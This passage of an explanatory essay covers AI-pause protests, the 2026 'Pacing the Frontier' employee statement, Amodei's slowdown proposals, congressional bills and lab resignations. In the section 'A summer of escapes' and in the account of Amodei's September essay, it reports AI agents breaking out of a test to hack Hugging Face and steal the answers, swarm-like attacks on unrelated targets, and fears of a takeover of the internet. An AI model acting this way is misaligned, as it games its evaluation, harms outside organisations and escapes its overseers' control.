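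By then Trazzi was insisting that a chief executive who "expects" to pause has not committed to pausing. Anthropic had used that kind of language in June. Hassabis's "I think so" also falls short by that standard. Even a firm promise might not last. Stop The AI Race complained that in February Anthropic had dropped an earlier commitment to pause if its own AI became too dangerous.

Later in 2026, after Amodei and Altman had called for the government to pace AI development, Trazzi's group organised a march to San Francisco's City Hall to ask the city to declare an emergency and enforce a pause on frontier development within its borders. The demand no longer included a condition about other companies. The pause would have stopped work at Anthropic's and OpenAI's San Francisco offices while labs elsewhere carried on, so the demand was much closer to what Reichstadter had wanted a year earlier.

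On 23 November 2026, 22-year-old Elliot Callender began another hunger strike outside Anthropic. He was on his tenth day when Pho (2026) reported on him in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*. His demands include an end to recursive self-improvement and to all of Anthropic's AI training and development. Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, reported that he also wants the company to spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. But he listed eight conditions and would stop if Anthropic met any one of them, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). One of his requests is for a warning that AI might kill everyone. Like Reichstadter, Callender is asking for a full stop while leaving the company a much easier way to end his fast.

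### Pause AI, Stop AI and breaking the law

Before the strike, Reichstadter had been part of a dispute within the protest movement. Joep Meindertsma founded Pause AI in the Netherlands in May 2023. Its name was inspired by the pause letter of that March, and the Future of Life Institute later became its largest single funder. Holly Elmore runs a separate American organisation, Pause AI US. Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner were involved in Pause AI before they launched Stop AI in 2024. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. They had wanted to use illegal civil disobedience, which Pause AI forbids.

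Reichstadter said that Stop AI and Pause AI also differ in their aims. In an interview on the 16th day of his fast, published as *Day 16 hunger strike Guido Reichstadter interviewed*, he said that Stop AI considers superintelligence too dangerous ever to build, while Pause AI says nobody should build it until they can do so safely. Pause AI's position resembles the prohibition that the Future of Life Institute called for that October, which included conditions for lifting it.

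Protesters have faced jail for breaking the law. Members of Stop AI chained and locked the doors of OpenAI's offices and refused to leave. In August 2026 one of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher, began a seven-day jail sentence. IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026) described her as probably the first person to go to jail for protesting against AI. That seems to mean the first to serve a sentence, because police had already booked Reichstadter into the county jail in December 2025 for allegedly defying a court order to stay away from OpenAI.

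In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers warned police that Kirchner had threatened to murder people at the company's offices. He had allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader during an argument in which he reportedly suggested abandoning the group's commitment to nonviolence. He then disappeared, and he was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI says it removed both of its founders in 2025.

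On 10 April 2026 someone tried to firebomb Altman's home in San Francisco. The suspect, a 20-year-old man, also allegedly tried to smash the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn the building. Pause AI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said he had never been a member, though he had used both groups' public forums. Pause AI counted 34 messages from him over two years and said none contained an explicit call to violence, though in one he wrote that it was "time to actually act". Stop AI said he had asked whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when someone told him it would. These are the groups' own accounts, but nothing reported so far suggests that either encouraged him. In July he was still awaiting a preliminary hearing, and ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported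 that new details about his mental health had emerged in court.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who has long followed both groups, told Goldman that people who keep saying extinction is imminent can radicalise anxious young followers even if they never call for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against grouping people who campaign for regulation or a pause with those who want to destroy technology, and thought that ignoring such concerns breeds resentment. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, similarly argued that nonviolent protest gives frightened people "something other than violence to do". It is plausible both that warnings radicalise some people and that protest steers others away from violence, and one attack can't show which effect is stronger. If Weiss-Blatt is right, her criticism also applies to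 insiders who warn of extinction and to the chief executives who signed the 2023 statement about it.

### Sacrifice without inside knowledge

The strikers took their view of the danger largely from experts and insiders. Reichstadter cited Hinton and the 2023 statement, and complained that Anthropic was building a technology "that their CEO acknowledges puts my life at risk". He concluded that the CEO, Amodei, should stop building it.

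Willingness to make a sacrifice doesn't explain why he asked for much more than the insiders did. Kokotajlo had expected to lose most of his family's wealth by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit papers, yet two months later he asked only for employees' freedom to warn. Not all outsiders want a unilateral halt, either. Trazzi, who had done AI safety research, made his demand conditional on the other companies doing the same, and Anthropic itself said something similar nine months later.

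The strikers had no information that a company would have to respond to. When Vox exposed OpenAI's exit agreements in May 2024, OpenAI changed its policy within days. Reichstadter had only his hunger strike and arguments that were already public, and Anthropic was able to leave his letter unanswered.

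## The 2026 statement by current employees asking for the means to slow down

The hunger strikers of 2025 wanted a lab to stop, or at least to promise to stop if its rivals did. On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand people who worked at frontier labs published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help create ways to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Within seven weeks, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for an actual slowdown, and President Trump had rejected one.

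### A summer of escapes

In June, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to explicitly ask for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios. Seven weeks later, OpenAI gave the public a much more vivid reason to worry.

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its AI agents had escaped during a cybersecurity test. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the test's answers. Two models were involved: GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a more capable, unreleased research model. According to Nolan, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement, days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. OpenAI then deactivated the research model and restricted access to it.

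The damage was small, but the company that built the models had been slower to understand what was happening than the company the models attacked. Nolan also reported that several outside experts thought the episode might have reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company has pledged to pause development. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

*Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), from Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office, mentioned models from both OpenAI and Anthropic that had escaped and hacked real organisations. Amodei later wrote that the incidents at Anthropic and elsewhere were less severe than the Hugging Face attack, but that every lab should act as if that attack had happened to it.

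### What the statement asks for

"Pacing the Frontier" is three short paragraphs long. It argues that:

1. The leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.
2. If they succeed, AI might improve faster than people can understand or control it.
3. Society may therefore need the option to buy time.
4. Competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist.

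The employees ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They leave open whether and when to use the tools.

The statement does not describe these tools. They could include the inspections and licensed data centres in Kokotajlo's Plan A. A more technical option comes from research Mowshowitz linked to, which shows that a model's internal calculations can be reproduced exactly if the operator reports enough information. An inspector could presumably rerun a sample of a lab's work to check that its chips had done what the lab declared.

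Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, reviewed the statement clause by clause. He was glad it existed but called it "softpedaling". In his view it should have said that society may need "the option to stop" before automated research runs out of control, and he thought its references to security measures and oversight made the problem sound more manageable than it is. Mowshowitz agreed that Soares's wording was better but thought the statement would have lost many signatures if it had used the word "stop".

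### Who signed

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) is a GitHub user's copy of the signatory list and public comments, saved on the first day. Of the 1,134 signatories, 867 gave their names and 267 were anonymous.

| Employer | First-day signatories | Estimated share of staff the same evening |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 191 | 1.9% |
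| Meta | 62 | n/a |
| Others | 18 | n/a |

The percentages come from Andrew Trask, whose count Mowshowitz reproduced. They are rough because Trask used slightly later signature totals and took staff numbers from LinkedIn. The number of signatures reached 1,224 the next day and passed 1,300 by 4 August.

Senior staff were much more likely to sign. The signatories include Amodei, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Mowshowitz noticed that SpaceX, which now includes xAI, was conspicuously missing.

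Several signatories had taken part in the events of 2024. William Saunders, Daniel Ziegler and Neel Nanda had signed the right-to-warn letter. Saunders and Ziegler now work at Anthropic, as does Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's superalignment team with Sutskever. Jacob Coxon also signed the 2026 statement, less than two months before resigning from Anthropic.

In 2024, only one of the five current employees who signed the right-to-warn letter gave their name. About three quarters of those who signed the 2026 statement gave theirs. One reason is surely that their employers approved. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios, and Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with their chief executive. Only about 120 current and former employees backed California's SB 1047 in 2024, which took more nerve because OpenAI opposed the bill. The size of the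 2026 list shows how widely people at the labs share this worry, but it is weak evidence of what they would do against their employer's wishes.

### What the comments say

Nolan quoted Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers and said "they don't want a pause". Seventy signers added public comments, which mostly support his claim, with some clear exceptions.

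| Position in the comment | Number |
|---|---|
| Wants a slowdown now or soon | 6 |
| Wants binding rules from governments | 2 |
| Supports the statement, broadly as written | 52 |
| Supports it with reservations about slowing down or about how governments might do it | 10 |

A few comments could go in a neighbouring row, but the overall pattern would survive. None of the 70 asks for an immediate halt.

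Those who went further than the statement mostly thought the race itself was already dangerous. David Clyde, who works on pre-training at OpenAI, was "quite afraid" of every path that did not include a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, cited the Hugging Face attack as proof that the labs weren't ready. Jeff Klingner of Google hoped the statement would help by itself, because people in different labs and countries can coordinate more easily once they know the others also want to slow down. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation "now, before it's too late", a demand for oversight but not necessarily for a slowdown.

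The reservations were more varied. Dawn Song, a vice president for AI research at Meta, called pacing "heavy-handed" and said the world might never need it, but thought inventing it during a crisis would be worse. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warned that many proposals for a slowdown would concentrate power in a few hands, and Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI was wary of both regulatory capture and governments with access to such powerful technology. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that slowing down should mean moving effort into safety research, not doing less research.

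Most of the other 52 described speed or competition as the problem and wanted the option to slow down. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, said safety teams have to sprint every few months to prevent new risks and will at some point need more time. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pre-training there, wrote that the models do more of the work every month. An anonymous colleague said the debate inside the companies was whether AI would be "advancing itself past our control in two years or four".

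Two comments show most clearly how much stronger the employees' alarm could be than their demands. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, called building things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "an insane and suicidal thing to do", but did not ask anyone to stop. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want an international slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". He was asking for the means to impose one, and no other comment mentioned a measure that drastic.

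The 70 who commented are only 6% of the first-day signatories, and nearly all of them gave their names, so people with views their employers would dislike may well have signed without commenting.

### Amodei's call in September

On 12 September, days after Coxon's resignation had drawn enormous attention to the subject, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) went beyond the statement he had signed: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had behaved like a fanatical group, attacking targets unrelated to their task and sacrificing themselves for the group's success. He feared that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet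 within 6 to 12 months.

He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too simple to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. But he argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could now greatly reduce the risk, because researchers could spend it studying models that do deceive and cheat. This answers the common question of how researchers would use a pause. It also implies that the labs should keep building until their models are dangerous enough to be worth studying, which is hard to do safely.

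Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need the government's help, because some of this coordination is legally difficult.
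3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, with serious attention to checking compliance.

He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft agreed within hours, while Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed.

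### The November plan and its waiting period

On 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh summarised its five parts:

- a risk assessment whenever a lab starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents;
- compulsory testing by the government or licensed outsiders, with the power to block both releases and internal training;
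- outside evaluators inside every lab;
- a waiting period before a much more capable model may help build the next one;
- capability thresholds that a lab may not cross without matching progress on safety and security.

Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days to weaken the feedback loop in automated AI research. A lab could still do research during the wait, but only with its older models. If a lab produced a new generation every six months, a 90-day wait would leave it without its best model's help for about half of each cycle, and a 60-day wait for about a third.

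Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which in the same example would cover only 8% of the cycle. During those two weeks, its staff may use the new model for safety and security work but not to make future models more capable. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company also delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called that "very substantial" in a race where the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. According to Parekh, Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve, and is moving more than 100 technical staff into safety and security. Amodei described these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

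In the essay, Amodei also rejected the hunger strikers' demand, writing that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In June the company had said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if its rivals verifiably did the same. The two positions are compatible if he now means only an open-ended or unilateral pause, but the November wording is noticeably less favourable to pausing.

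### What the administration said and did

In September, Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). Soon afterwards he called the risks a hoax and efforts to limit AI part of a "SICK conspiracy", and presented himself as a sufficient guardrail (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026).

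David Sacks, his adviser on AI, gave a fuller answer. He said the labs should slow down themselves and stop asking for anything in return, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He wanted product liability to discipline them by making them pay for the harm their products cause, and he opposed a system of government approval. Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks also suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated".

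The government has been less hands-off than its language suggests. Even before the July statement, it had restricted the release of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force in October under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. By December, that body had given frontier developers until the end of the year to hire outside safety auditors. According to Amodei, a White House accord had also recommended industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The administration has thus rejected slowing down while accepting several of the checks that a slowdown would need.

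One reader of Mowshowitz's post had predicted the rejection. He argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, as when OpenAI's staff got Altman reinstated in 2023, but that employees don't have that leverage over Washington. The letter did help prepare the way for a policy debate, but so far his prediction has held for its central request, an international effort.

### China, capture and the charge of not slowing down

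*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes an administration that sees AI above all as a contest with China. If the US slows and China doesn't, China catches up. This is a serious objection to a long American slowdown, and Amodei accepts part of it. He wants tighter controls on chip exports to China and says American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. A six-week delay fits easily within that lead, and so would a 90-day wait, although the wait would apply to every new generation and the lost time could add up. The objection is much weaker against the July statement, which asked for tools that would let both countries slow down together, and a government that distrusts China has more need of a way to check what China is doing.

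According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), Sacks dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning companies bending regulation to serve themselves. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) likewise asked whether the labs simply wanted to keep out new competitors. Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed the July statement, replied to the charge when it first appeared, writing in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that everyone he knew who had signed was sincere. That is believable, but a rule that sincere people support can still protect their employer.

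The proposals themselves are better evidence. Amodei's November plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and so exempt small newcomers. It would also leave states free to pass stronger laws, which a company seeking protection from regulation would hardly want. But in October Politico had published a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than a rival bill in Congress and thought it might even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. This suggests that the company may use its influence more to get gentler rules for itself than to burden its competitors. Amodei's plan, published six weeks after the draft, was considerably tougher.

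Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial incentives were driving a dangerous race, but argued that Anthropic should not be trusted to set the pace because it was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups made the same point in a letter to Senate leaders. They asked that any federal law let the government, not the companies, set binding safety standards.

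The last complaint is that the labs have not slowed down. It was fair in September, when Kokotajlo put it to the Senate. Anthropic's six-week delay has since weakened the complaint a little, though the delay applies only to the pre-training of one model and would not by itself stop the company from improving its existing models. The delay also complicates the labs' main excuse. The July statement said that competition prevents any company from slowing alone, and Sacks said they should slow down anyway. Anthropic has now shown that a lab can slow down somewhat without its rivals, and its share price rose about 8% the morning it announced the delay. Nobody has yet tested how much longer a delay investors would accept.

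### The bills before Congress in December

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals for regulating frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. That is a large change from July, when the original version of the FRONTIER Act, one of the three, aimed to replace a "patchwork" of state rules with uniform national standards (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

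| Proposal | Main sponsors | What sets it apart | Step on the scale of demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards | 2 |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | No lab may release an advanced model without approval | 2 |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Puts government evaluators inside labs and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow | 2 and 4 |

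All three would mainly impose binding oversight. The power to block a model could delay one lab for a long time, but the others could continue as long as their own models passed. Only the SAFE AI Act would let the government slow all frontier development in the United States, which is more than the July statement requested and close to what Amodei proposed in November. None of the three would ban superintelligence or stop frontier development. A Commerce Department regulator also could not slow development in China, so the international effort that the employees asked for would still depend on diplomacy.

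The SAFE AI Act would also be slow to take effect. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, most of its measures would not begin until 18 months later, in the middle of 2028. That is about when Kokotajlo expects an AI lab to be able to do without its human programmers.

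## The resignations of 2026

Jacob Coxon signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, while he worked at Anthropic. He resigned six weeks later with a warning that drew far more attention than any previous insider's. Several other people left the labs with public complaints that year, but their concerns differed, and the two who resigned in February had very little in common.

### Two departures in February

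Mrinank Sharma, the head of safeguards research at Anthropic, posted a two-page resignation letter on X. He wrote that the world was "in peril" from "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI and bioweapons were only two. Gizmodo pointed out that he did not name the others, though a footnote on the "poly-crisis" cited a book about CosmoErotic Humanism. He gave few specifics about Anthropic either, writing that he had constantly felt "pressures to set aside what matters most". Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reported that he had found it difficult to make sure the organisation's principles guided its actions. He planned to study poetry and become "invisible".

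Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, announced her resignation the same week in a guest essay for the New York Times. She objected to OpenAI bringing advertising into ChatGPT. People had told the chatbot about their medical fears, relationships and careers, which gave the company what she called an unprecedented "archive of human candor". She argued that an advertising business built on that archive would have reasons to influence users in ways nobody yet knows how to detect or prevent. OpenAI had promised to label the ads and keep them from affecting ChatGPT's answers. Hitzig expected OpenAI to weaken that promise once it depended on the money, and compared its path to Facebook's.

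Neither Hitzig nor Sharma asked for a halt. OpenAI could have dropped the ads to satisfy Hitzig and still gone on training larger models. Sharma's letter was more of a personal farewell than a demand.

Tech Brew's *One exit after another* presented the two resignations, together with the departure of two xAI co-founders, as a sign that the people responsible for keeping AI safe were leaving over ethical concerns. That description fits the co-founders poorly, since both posted friendly goodbyes. But OpenAI did break up another safety-minded team that week, the seven-person mission alignment group, as it had done with its superalignment and AGI readiness teams in 2024. Tech Brew also mentioned a researcher still working at Anthropic who had told the New Yorker that he often wondered if "maybe we should just stop". He came closer to the idea of a halt than either of the people who had resigned.

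### Coxon's charges against two companies

Coxon announced his resignation on X on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pre-training research, which aims to make models more capable. Most of the people who left OpenAI with warnings in 2024 had worked on safety or policy, and ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) mistakenly described Coxon as a safety researcher too. From his pre-training work, he knew firsthand how fast the models were improving and how his colleagues talked about it, but he was less well placed to judge whether a lab had followed its safety procedures.

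His central claim was that AI developers themselves "earnestly believe" the technology could kill everyone by 2030. He said that many executives and senior researchers choose milder words for the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private.

He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. In posts reproduced by Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, he said many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said people at Anthropic understand the stakes well but are "locked in a race to get there first", because they believe nobody else will act responsibly.

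These charges call for different remedies. OpenAI's staff might behave differently if they took the danger more seriously. According to Coxon, Anthropic's staff already take it seriously but carry on because they expect somebody worse to win if they stop. Another warning is unlikely to change their minds, but an agreement that also bound their rivals might.

He also objected to a private company making this decision. He called entering the last stretch of the race a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch from a company's internal chat. He argued that trying to solve alignment at top speed would make sense only for someone extraordinarily confident that there was no better way.

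Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He nonetheless claimed that the company was not acting responsibly, apparently because he thought joining the race was itself irresponsible, however careful Anthropic was. He expected that a company under pressure to race would eventually "skip steps in the oversight process". He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pressing ahead.

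The companies' plans at the time support his description of a race. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that both labs had taken steps to pause training while they investigated how their models had attacked outside companies. Yet on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August, less than six weeks after it disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

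Coxon ended by asking other lab researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system "without a rigorous understanding of its mind". He also asked whether they should keep their heads down because it was happening anyway or "call for different conditions". He left them to decide what those conditions should be and, unlike Yoshua Bengio a month later, did not tell them to resign.

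### The equity he left behind

Anthropic's employees have to stay six months before any of their equity vests, and Coxon left after four. The company was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so staying two more months might have made him a lot of money. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

Giving up equity is good evidence that Coxon was sincere, though he sacrificed less than Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to in 2024. Unlike Kokotajlo, Coxon gave up equity he had not yet earned, and he still owns some in OpenAI. A critic who believes that talk of extinction advertises powerful products could say he still has something to gain, but publicly accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives and wanting the labs to slow down were unlikely to raise the value of his shares.

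### What policy he supports

Many readers overlooked two policy ideas in Coxon's posts. He was optimistic about "pacing agreements between U.S. labs", which he thought incidents like the Hugging Face attack had made more likely. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, and wrote that doing so might require costly measures "such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

Like a full halt, Coxon's ban would stop the labs from making any model more capable, but only temporarily. He did not suggest how long it should last or what would have to happen before it ended. He also did not call for the ban outright, saying only that preventing a global race "may require" it.

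Coxon had several chances to ask for more in the following weeks. On 13 September, the day after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, he told ABC's "This Week" that the call was "great" and "a substantial step towards what I was talking about, needing some sort of slowdown". On 5 October he testified to the New York City Council, which was considering ten bills on AI. According to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026), he said that AI could have tremendous benefits but was more likely to spiral out of control without transparency and safeguards.

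Coxon therefore belongs at step 4 (a slowdown or conditional pause) on the scale from free speech to a full halt, and he also supports the oversight at step 2. His signature in July had put him only at step 3. He did not call for a lasting ban on superintelligence or an immediate halt to development in any of these statements.

His testimony was much bleaker than his requests would suggest. He told the council that "on the current path" humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI, and that this could end in extinction. But he thought the labs could still agree to leave that path, so he had reason to recommend agreements between companies.

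### The colleagues who agreed and stayed

Employees who left AI labs earlier had mostly spoken out alone, but within a day of Coxon's posts, two people who led safety research at Anthropic publicly agreed with much of what he wrote, and neither resigned.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but conceded that it had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

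Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on overseeing AI systems, stressed that he was speaking for himself. By Nolan's account, he wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that can "nudge" them towards better behaviour. He also wrote that companies keep building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Coxon, who had quit, mentioned only the fear of competitors when he described Anthropic, so Marks was harsher on the industry on this point. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quoted his remark that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

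A third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg.

All this supports Coxon's report of what people at the labs believe, which was the part of his warning that outsiders could least check. It does not show that the belief is right, because Hubinger and Marks were judging the same unfinished science with much the same arguments. Hubinger also did not accept the charge of irresponsibility. He agreed with Coxon that the danger was enormous and that nobody had a plan, but he thought a company in that position could still be doing its best. That disagreement helps explain why Hubinger stayed and Coxon left.

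### The complaint that he had no evidence and no remedy

Two days after the resignation, Forlini (2026) objected in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon had not pointed to any project that somebody could shut down, published emails or screenshots of leaders ignoring a warning, or proposed legislation or a better way of doing research. She thought Coxon was more likely to create anxiety than change. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting" and expected the resulting fear to produce terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, because he had revealed nothing about their practices that was not already public.

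Platformer had made much the same complaint about the right-to-warn letter in 2024, but the signers of that letter could answer that confidentiality agreements kept them from giving details. Coxon answered that the danger was not a secret. He told Axios that serious leaders in the industry were already on record as expecting "the potential for human extinction". The heads of three leading labs had signed a statement about it in 2023. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5%, or 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI.

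This is a good reply to anyone who wanted leaked proof that the labs think their work is dangerous, since Hubinger's post proved that as well as any document could. The reply works less well for the claim that the companies were behaving irresponsibly, because conduct leaves evidence. Coxon later offered a little of that evidence when he told the council that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that "people do not check it that carefully anymore". A lab could confirm or refute this from its own records, and a regulator could ask to see them.

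Krietzberg was right that this was not whistleblowing in the usual sense. Coxon took an argument to the public rather than a report to the authorities, which is what California's SB 53 protects. The critics exaggerated when they said he had no remedy. Forlini was right that Coxon had proposed no legislation, but Coxon's posts named both agreements between labs and a possible ban on improving models, though without any detail about how either would work.

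Forlini also saw an advantage in his vagueness. If one researcher could speak out without having to prove anything, others might find it easier to do the same.

### Others who spoke out, and what the companies replied

Bilal Chughtai worked on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind until he left in July. He went public only in mid-September, about a week after Coxon, which fits Forlini's guess. The News International's *Former Google DeepMind researcher warns autonomous AI could wipe out humanity* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI has "the potential to kill us all" and that time to avoid this may be running out. He thought people could still develop AI safely if they coordinated to end the "manic race" between companies, and he asked for a slowdown (step 4) to a pace "that society can handle".

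Alex Turner had left Google DeepMind in June for a different reason. He told the New York council that he had tried to stop Google from signing a Pentagon deal "with no restrictions against killer robots or mass spying". Gioino (2026) reported in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* that Turner had sent Demis Hassabis, then the lab's chief executive, 25 pages of contract language and oversight measures. Hassabis passed them to two senior policy executives, and Google signed before the executives had finished evaluating the proposals. Turner gave names and a sequence of events, which Coxon's critics had asked for.

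Of the people who left in 2026, Hitzig and Turner made the most specific complaints. Each objected to a commercial decision that OpenAI or Google had already made. Coxon and Chughtai warned about something that has not happened yet, so they had less to document.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October. He called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) by Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Robinson was much better placed than Coxon to know how OpenAI's safety work compared with its public description. His judgement therefore deserves particular weight, although "broken" is no more specific than anything Coxon wrote.

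Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately responded when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) asked for comment on Coxon's resignation. Executives at both companies had until then mostly argued that safety and capability do not conflict, because more powerful models usually follow their users' intentions better. But, as Nolan noted, a more powerful model can do more harm when it fails to follow them.

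*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had agreed to send staff to the council hearing after the council's speaker, Julie Menin, warned that she could subpoena them. SpaceX's AI unit did not attend despite a subpoena, and Stan (2026), in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*, reported that Menin planned to take it to court. Coxon appeared voluntarily and in person, while Turner and Kokotajlo testified remotely under subpoena. Kokotajlo warned that a lab might think it had solved a safety problem when it had "just applied some duct tape".

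Menin asked each company to quantify the risk in the worst case, and none could. The former employees and Hubinger had been more willing to give numbers:

| Person | What might happen | Chance | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, still at Anthropic | AI kills all humans | Over 10% | Within a decade |
| Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind | AI takeover | About one in three | No date given |
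| Jacob Coxon, formerly of OpenAI and Anthropic | Humanity loses control of AI | Over 50% on the current path | No date given |

Coxon's and Hubinger's estimates may differ less than they seem to. Humans could lose control of AI without dying out, so someone could consistently hold both.

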